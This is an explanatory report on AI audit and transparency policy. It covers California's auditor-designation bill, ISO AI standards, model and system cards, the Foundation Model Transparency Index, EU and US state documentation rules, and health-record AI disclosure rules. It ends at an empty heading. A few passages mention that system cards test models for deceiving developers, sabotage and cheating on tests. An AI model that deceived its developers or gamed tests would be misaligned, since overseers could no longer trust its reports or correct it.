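SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a more select status, the "independent verification organization" (IVO). By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, taking into account failings such as false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

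No company has to hire an IVO. The main legal incentive to hire one is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for compliance with California law and a more demanding one for safety. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its standards. California will therefore decide which auditors are competent, but not what they should check. The agency must convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, but it doesn't have to write any.

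Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin on the day California's criteria are due, and California's register may open a year later. Some firms could therefore audit a frontier developer in Illinois before any state has examined their qualifications.

As introduced, Virginia's House Bill 797 would have had a state technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. The final act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must examine whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, which is a good place to start because without them a licensing agency could judge an auditor's credentials but not its results. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could license IVOs.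 The report was due on November 1, 2026, and the Transparency Coalition, which supports licensing, expects a bill in early 2027.

### Three international standards

ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have published three standards that cover the company, the individual AI system and the certifier.

| Standard | What it covers | Who uses it | Can a company get a certificate? |
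|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | Developers and deployers | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | How to assess one system's impact | Developers and deployers | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | How certifiers should audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiers and accreditors | No |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. A company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, monitor how well its measures work and correct problems, then repeat the cycle. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it must also do an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people or society.

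ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to do that assessment. It is guidance, so nobody can be certified against it, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The organisation decides when to assess a system, what to include and who is responsible.
2. It sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and a scale for rating impacts.
3. It describes the system, its data, its model and the setting in which people will use it.
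4. It identifies who could be affected and lists the likely benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse.
5. It chooses measures to reduce the harms.
6. It records the results, has someone approve them, and reviews the assessment as the system or its use changes.

The organisation has a lot of freedom in the second step. The supermarket chain could decide that ranking CVs is not a sensitive use, a choice it does not have under the EU AI Act.

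Companies get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from private certifiers, because ISO itself does not certify anyone. The certifier audits the company in two stages. According to Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, it first reads the company's documents and then checks whether the company follows them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers by adding rules on AI to ISO's general standard for bodies that certify management systems, according to ISO (2025). Accreditors can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA reports that the UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. Accreditation is the closest thing AI auditing has to an international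 system for overseeing certifiers. But a firm can sell certificates without it, so a buyer should find out who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

### What a certificate says about a model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair" (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

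Suppose the company that makes the CV-ranking software wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its tests show that the software shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women. The company records the gap, a manager with the right authority accepts the risk, and the company schedules another test in a year. A certifier could find that all of this meets the standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't define an unacceptable risk. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that the definition has to come from the company's circumstances, its contracts or the law.

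A certificate may also cover only part of a company. The certificate that Amazon's cloud business obtained in November 2024 covered only four services, including Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Transcribe (AWS). AWS passed its first yearly audit in November 2025 with no findings. A frontier developer can release several models between two such audits and keep its certificate without a certifier testing any of them.

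The certificate still has some value. A supplier that has assigned responsibilities and kept records should find it easier to answer the questions that Berrick's companies struggled to get answered. Bologa says the certificate gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI, and names Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. She calls it AI's "first global trust mark", which fairly describes how companies use it, but a customer who sees the mark may well assume that someone has tested the product. The certificate also doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because that presumption requires a harmonised European standard.

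There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Explore Agentic, an online glossary, says the number passed 100 in January 2026. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026. Both sources are weak, but adoption is clearly at an early stage, since accredited certification began only in 2024 or 2025, according to *LAAF* (2026). By comparison, ISO's 2024 survey counted 96,709 certificates for its information security standard (GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025)). If ISO added ISO/IEC 42001 to that survey and kept its usual method, the count would still be incomplete, because the survey includes only certificates from accredited certifiers (IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021)).

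### Whether auditing can become a profession

The accountancy profession trains and examines individual accountants, and can expel them for misconduct. In *Going pro?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen consider whether AI assurance could become a profession too.

One difficulty is deciding what the exam would test. Someone who audits hiring software needs statistics and employment law, while someone who audits a frontier developer may need to understand biological weapons and computer security. A single qualification would probably be shallow, and a separate one for each field would have few candidates. A shared code of conduct is more realistic, because rules on conflicts of interest and honest reporting can be much the same in every field.

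Strict licensing could also exclude useful critics. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software without needing any company's permission, and a licensing law with a broad definition of "audit" could have stopped them. AB 1405 seems to avoid this because it defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and the audits it covers examine internal controls that outside researchers usually can't see.

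Britain is taking a slower approach than California. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, which could later become the basis for certifying individual professionals. The government also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods. Delaying certification avoids fixing qualifications before anyone knows which skills matter, but until it exists, a bad auditor can ignore the code and keep selling audits.

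In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2025), Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board responsible for developing audit standards and keeping them up to date as AI changes. They argue that simply writing more standards could do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and companies ignore them. Their precedents include finance, aviation and nuclear power.

The EU's platform audits support the case for a standards board. The audit firms disagreed about how ongoing Commission investigations should affect their audit opinions, and a board could have settled the question before any of them started work.

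California's abandoned commission would have been close to such a board. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a serious objection, telling legislators that no seven people could know enough to set audit standards for health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The Assembly committee suggested having working groups draft the standards for each field. The board could then concentrate on questions common to all audits, such as how much evidence an auditor needs and when an auditor may decline to reach a conclusion. It would have much more trouble deciding how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, because scientists don't agree on that.

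Manheim and colleagues make a good case for an AI audit board, but it would also need the power to inspect auditors' work. A board that only published standards would do little about an auditor who falsely claimed to follow them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a board that inspects, and can punish, the firms that audit public companies.

### The objection that state rules add fragmentation

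BSA (2026) opposed both California bills, saying that the state should build on national and international work "rather than create a separate regime that adds fragmentation". TechNet, another trade group, told the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes, and that companies could face conflicting versions of best practice.

The final acts deal with much of this. Legislators removed the more demanding set of safety standards, which was TechNet's main target. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and to let companies reuse audits written for similar requirements elsewhere if those audits also meet California's requirements. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, which can include ISO's. An auditor could probably use much of the same work in Illinois and California.

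In a letter of August 25, BSA (2026) replied that "to the extent practicable" does not guarantee alignment, so California's criteria could still diverge from international ones. That is true, but international standards don't yet cover every kind of AI audit. ISO/IEC 42006 is for firms that certify management systems, not for those that check whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. If California had waited for an international standard for those checks, Illinois's audits would probably have started first.

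BSA's position is also somewhat circular. In 2025 it opposed mandatory audits partly because auditors had no agreed standards or rules of conduct. In 2026 it called rules for auditors premature partly because California had not required private companies to have audits. BSA prefers that companies run risk management programmes and write impact assessments, which need not involve an outsider. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, which sells audits.

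BSA is more convincing on qualifications. SB 813 does not require an IVO to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, yet customers and courts may take the state's designation as proof of quality. The agency can and should add such requirements when it writes the criteria.

Some fragmentation will remain if more states create registers, because an auditor might have to pay fees and meet slightly different independence rules in each. This would add little to the cost of a frontier developer's audit, but it would matter more to a small firm auditing hiring software in several states. A federal licence like the one in the Great American AI Act could spare frontier auditors the duplication, but it wouldn't help firms that audit hiring tools.

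## Model cards and public reports on foundation models

Foundation models are large general models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that companies use to build many different products. Few have had anything like a full outside audit, so customers, researchers and governments depend mainly on what the developers publish. Until 2025 developers published mostly by choice. The EU and California have since made some documentation compulsory, and New York and Illinois will follow. Companies now publish longer documents than the inventors of the model card had in mind, but often leave out basic facts about how they made the model.

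### From model card to system card

Mitchell and colleagues designed their 2019 model card template for models that perform a single task, such as detecting smiles. Practice has changed considerably since then. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers a general-purpose model released in November 2025.

| Subject | 2019 template | Claude Opus 4.5 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two pages | About 150 pages |
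| Use | Intended uses, intended users, and uses to avoid | Mostly tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests |
| Performance | Error rates for each group of people and for combinations of groups | Scores on tests of coding, reasoning and other skills, plus some tests for bias |
| Training data | As much detail as on the test data, where possible | Broad categories, such as public web pages and data from users who opted in |
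| Dangerous abilities | No separate section | Help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |
| Misbehaviour by the model | No separate section | Deception, sabotage and cheating on tests |

The additions make sense, since the question of whether a model would deceive its developer did not arise for a smile detector. Dropping most error rates by group is also reasonable, because a general model has no single task on which Anthropic could measure one error rate for women and another for men. Anthropic instead reports a test that asks the model ambiguous questions about people and checks whether it falls back on stereotypes. But a software company that built a CV-ranking product on this model would learn little from the card about how the product treats women's CVs, and would have to measure that itself.

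The missing facts about how Anthropic built the model are harder to justify. The card doesn't give the model's size or the computing power and energy used to train it. OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023, when it left GPT-4's size, hardware, training computation and data out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

While system cards were voluntary, companies could publish them late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April because the company didn't consider it a frontier model.

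### Gaps in ordinary model cards

Most model cards come from smaller developers, who post them on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of these cards. According to the summary in *MetaGAI* (2026), the cards varied widely in quality, and sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads of those models rose moderately. A good card may therefore attract users, but the increase is evidently too small to persuade most developers to write one.

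Newer studies have found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects. More than 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. Explaining this is a lot to ask of someone who publishes a small model. A more worrying finding is that the cards often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

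Popular projects have the same problem. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined the documentation of 240 widely used projects, such as models with at least 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face. Developers reported plenty about performance but too little about risks, updates and who is accountable. Only one person classified the documents, so the details are uncertain, but the finding is consistent with the other studies.

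*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards of models that anyone can download and run. The cards of 288 models contained safety keywords about information security, 256 had keywords about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 183 had keywords about harmful bias. Whether a card mentioned such topics depended more on which company wrote it than on the model's popularity or technical features.

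A keyword in a model card is weak evidence that the developer ran a test, because many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". They didn't describe any test or the conditions under which the safeguards fail. The cards also tended to omit what a model had learned from other models. Developers often train a new model on text generated by an existing one, and the new model can pick up the older one's behaviour, including which topics it refuses to discuss. Without this information, a company that downloads the new model can't tell where the model's behaviour comes from or whom to ask about it.

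### What developers report about social effects

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers report about their own models with what outsiders report. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They graded the reporting on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes;
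- sensitive content, such as hate speech;
- unequal performance for different groups;
- environmental costs;
- privacy;
- financial costs;
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

A report scored 0 on a subject for no information, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without enough context, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' reports averaged 2.64.

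The method probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias was included because it reported on bias, while a developer's report scored zero for every subject it skipped. The grades also measure the level of detail, not the quality of the evaluation. But the developers' average of 0.77 is poor even without the comparison, because a vague mention of a subject scores higher.

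Google averaged 1.30 across the seven subjects, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic's score doesn't reflect much of what is in its system cards, because Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons. Anthropic also scored zero on both environmental costs and labour, which shows that a very long card can have nothing on some subjects.

Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they can't find out how much energy a company used or what it paid its data workers. Only 8% of developers' reports covered these workers, and third parties reported almost nothing about them. The average score for reporting on environmental impact also fell, from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 average covers only four models, but scores were low in later quarters with many more models.

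The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid so they don't look bad. Another said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us". These motives would explain why companies stopped reporting figures they used to publish, but ten interviews are too few to show how common they are.

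### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on their openness since 2023. The latest edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, uses 100 indicators. Each describes one thing a company could disclose and is worth one point:

- 34 concern what went into the model, including data, labour, computing power and energy;
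- 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it;
- 36 concern its use, including who uses it, what the company forbids and how it handles incidents.

For example, a company can earn one point by naming its five largest sources of licensed data and another by disclosing how it paid for them. The researchers asked companies to submit a report on their flagship model. Six didn't, so the researchers searched public sources for information on them, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. They also let companies clarify their practices.

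| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

The averages, which rose in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, are not directly comparable because each edition measured something slightly different. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and companies disclosed new information on about 17 indicators each, which explains much of the rise. In 2025 they rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which lowered the average.

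Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025. Rankings are also safer to compare across editions than scores, because every company in an edition is assessed on the same indicators. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-last in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025 (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

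The index measures disclosure, not good conduct, so a company that trains its model on customers' conversations gets points for admitting it. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. Even so, the index shows that companies are least willing to discuss training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effect that use has. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure the model, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

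Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. If that is right, an index can push companies to a minimum level of transparency but won't raise it much further.

### The EU's documentation form

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, gives companies one way to comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form that specifies which information is meant for which readers.

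| Reader | What they get | When |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities | The whole form, including the model's design, how the provider obtained its data, and the computation and energy used in training | On request |
| Companies that build products on the model | Permitted uses, inputs and outputs, licence, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data | Without asking, with further information normally within 14 days of a request |
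| The public | A separate summary of the training data | When the model goes on the EU market |

A company building CV-ranking software on a general-purpose model would be entitled to the information in the second row. It would be clearly better off than the companies Berrick consulted, whose suppliers could refuse to provide it. But the form has no field for error rates by sex or ethnicity, so the company would still have to measure those itself.

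Providers write the public summary using a template from the Commission. They name the large public datasets they used and say whether they used licensed data, users' data or text generated by other models. For web data they collected, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A newspaper could therefore find out whether a provider took a lot of text from its website, but not which articles. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

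The Act partly exempts open-source models. Their providers must publish the data summary but don't need to complete the documentation for authorities and downstream companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This spares volunteers and small developers a lot of work, but it also exempts much of Hugging Face, where documentation is often poor, from the main requirement.

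Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code when the duties began. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their index, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. That could easily be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

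The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

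The last of these may be the most useful, because a company that needs the documentation will soon notice if it is missing or wrong. The AI Office can't check everything, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The requests show that the office has started checking, but it isn't yet clear how many providers comply.

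### Transparency reports in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states require frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. All three laws use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as Illinois's audit requirement.

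Under SB 53, a developer must publish its report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card, so companies that already published thorough ones had little extra to write, but they cannot release a covered model first and document it later.

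| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

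These requirements do not specify how thorough a developer must be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer could summarise its tests for biological weapons risks in one paragraph or fifty pages and meet the requirement either way. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already say they do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, likewise found that state bills passed when they mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed.

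*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Such rules do become outdated quickly. A 2019 law might have required the nine sections of the original model card but nothing on whether a model sabotages its developer's tests.

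The main objection is that nobody has to check the reports. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, says that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments as well as their plans, so Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) understates the law when it concludes that SB 53 yields only a "disclosure of intentions". But the public can't compare the summary with the assessment behind it.

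Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. They want the disclosures to provide evidence for later laws. California has put the first half of this bargain into effect, but the report says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

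There is little evidence so far on whether companies comply. California's requirements had been in force for less than a year by late 2026, and New York's had not yet taken effect. An outsider can easily check that a report exists and appeared on time, but checking its accuracy requires access to internal documents, like the access METR had at Anthropic and Illinois's auditors will have. California's law does not routinely give anyone this access.

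### NIST's draft documentation standard

A company that sells the same model in the EU, California and New York now has to describe it in several formats. A shared standard could reduce the duplication and make the documents easier to compare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on one, starting with an early text it calls a "zero draft". NIST collects comments on the draft and intends to pass the result to a standards organisation, which would develop it into a voluntary standard.

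The non-profit Partnership on AI arranged for NIST to discuss the draft with a committee of companies and described the meeting in *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026). The most promising idea is to combine a universal template with industry "profiles". The template would define the fields that every document shares. A profile would specify what those fields mean in finance or health care, where software already has its own model cards.

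A profile for hiring software, for instance, could define "performance" to include the shares of men and of women shortlisted at the cutoff recruiters use. The supermarket chain could then compare two suppliers' documents directly, whereas now one supplier might report accuracy and the other an impact ratio based on the median score. But each industry might write its profile to suit its suppliers and leave out whatever they would rather not measure.

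The companies also asked for plain language, worked examples, and trials with businesses outside the technology industry. These requests are sensible because people such as recruiters and bank managers have to use the documents. A standard can make documents clearer and more consistent, but it can't make a supplier run a test it has skipped. As long as the standard is voluntary, the suppliers with the most to hide can also ignore it.

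### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. Details of a model's weaknesses and safeguards could help an attacker, which is also the security argument for redacting audit reports. Competition is a weaker but still valid reason, since a company that spent heavily on finding the right mixture of training data loses its advantage if rivals can copy it.

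Other reasons deserve less sympathy. Reuel and colleagues suspect that dataset documentation has spread slowly partly because companies worry about revealing that they used data unlawfully. The worry is understandable, because Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion in 2025. But the people whose work a company copied need this information to defend their rights, so legal risk is an argument for a disclosure law. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, xAI has used trade secrecy to challenge another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

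Disclosing an energy figure or a data worker's wage seems unlikely to give away a secret. Meta scored 2.75 out of 3 for reporting its environmental impact while competing with companies that reported almost nothing. IBM's score of 95 points suggests that a company can disclose almost everything on the index and stay in business. IBM is not racing to build the most capable model, so its example is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM found that such companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers probably ask for documentation before they buy, which most chatbot users never do.

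EU rules give sensitive details to regulators and only a summary to the public. This protects most secrets, and it works if regulators have enough staff to read what they receive. But independent researchers, who have done the most detailed work on bias, get only the public summary.

California gives companies more discretion, letting developers redact what they publish on much the same terms as Illinois sets for audit reports. A cautious lawyer will tend to redact too much, because a company can be sued over what it reveals but is unlikely to be punished for a redaction that outsiders cannot examine. Legislators could limit this by listing facts that developers must always publish. Energy use and data workers' pay would be good candidates, since neither helps an attacker and outsiders cannot otherwise find them out.

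## Product information for AI in health care

Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health record software in the United States have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, set this requirement and has repealed it, effective December 28, 2026. Hospitals will still have the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public summaries of AI medical devices and an industry coalition's voluntary model card, but neither covers all the same tools or facts.

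### The 31 source attributes

ONC (2024) created the requirement in its HTI-1 rule, which sets conditions for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

HTI-1 covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. This includes both simple statistical risk scores and large neural networks. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that health record companies don't have to offer such tools, but those that do must provide the "source attributes", ONC's name for the 31 items.

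| Subject | Items | What the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | Developer's contact details, funding, the value the tool produces, and the type of output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Whose data trained the tool, whether it uses inputs such as race or age, how representative the data are, and how relevant they are to the intended setting |
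| Fairness | 2 | Steps to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, how and on which patients |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's own data and on outside data, and studies of effects on patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks accuracy and fairness, and the results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | Schedules for updating the tool and correcting poor performance |

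The record company fills in these items for every tool it supplies as part of its certified software, even if another company developed the tool. If a hospital buys a sepsis tool elsewhere and connects it to the record, the record company only has to provide the fields. The hospital can enter the information itself, but HTI-1 doesn't require the tool's supplier to provide any.

The information must be in plain language and available on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers must also manage the risks of the tools they supply. But HTI-1 sets no minimum accuracy and lets developers mark some items unavailable, including external validation, accuracy on outside data and effects on patients. A company that has tested its sepsis tool only on its own data can therefore comply by disclosing those results and marking the rest unavailable.

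### Choosing a sepsis tool

Those optional items can be the most important ones. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, reported that its sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a value of 0.63. The model, which Epic later overhauled, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

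A small community hospital considering a similar tool should look first at external validation, because a good result at a hospital with similar patients is much better evidence than the developer's own test. The intended patients and known limitations could rule the tool out immediately, for instance if the developer built it for adults on general wards and the hospital wants it for children. The description of the output also matters, because a tool that learned to predict when doctors would start treating sepsis may alert them too late to be useful.

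The developer's contact details and the type of output would not help the hospital judge whether the tool suits its patients. The funding source could reveal a conflict of interest but does not show how accurate the tool is. A general description of how the developer tried to make the tool fair is of little use without results for different groups.

Even with 31 complete answers, the hospital would not know how many alerts will be false, because that depends on how common sepsis is among its own patients. Suppose the tool catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, the tool raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% are correct. If only 20 of every 1,000 develop it, the tool raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are correct. Nurses who get that many false alerts might well start to ignore the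 alerts.

The hospital could do this calculation before buying the tool if the developer disclosed both error rates at the score that triggers an alert. HTI-1 requires measures of validity but doesn't specify which ones, so a developer can report only the area under the curve. The items on local accuracy and fairness would show directly how the tool performs at the hospital, but only after someone has tested it on the hospital's own data.

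### Whether hospitals use the information

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no evidence that the requirement had led hospitals to remove poor tools or test tools on their own data. In HTI-1, ONC had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone, but it now believed that such benefits were not appearing.

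This is weak evidence that nobody used the information. Hospitals had been able to see it for less than a year, and they have little reason to publish who viewed it. Companies that make electronic health record software, however, can count how often people use a feature. In the same document, ONC cites Epic's figure that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications using a different function, but it gives no usage figures for source attributes.

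ONC also reported, citing health record companies, that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. The companies' trade association had asked for deregulation in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. The companies are probably right about clinicians at the bedside, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert is unlikely to stop to read about training data. But HTI-1 didn't depend on bedside clinicians reading the information. It required access only for "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive put it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine, some commenters on the proposal said that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor tools.

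It is also unclear how well developers have filled in the fields. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022), which predates HTI-1, compared Epic's documents on 12 models with published reporting guidelines. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it. Those guidelines are far more detailed than HTI-1, so the result doesn't show how well Epic or other developers would complete HTI-1's 31 items.

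There is better evidence on how many hospitals test tools themselves. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test.

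ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) gives higher figures for 2024, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may count different survey answers as testing, so the difference is not necessarily an improvement. Both rely on hospitals' self-reports and cover years before hospitals could see the source attributes. ONC would need later surveys to find out whether seeing the attributes led more hospitals to test their tools.

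### The arguments over HTI-5

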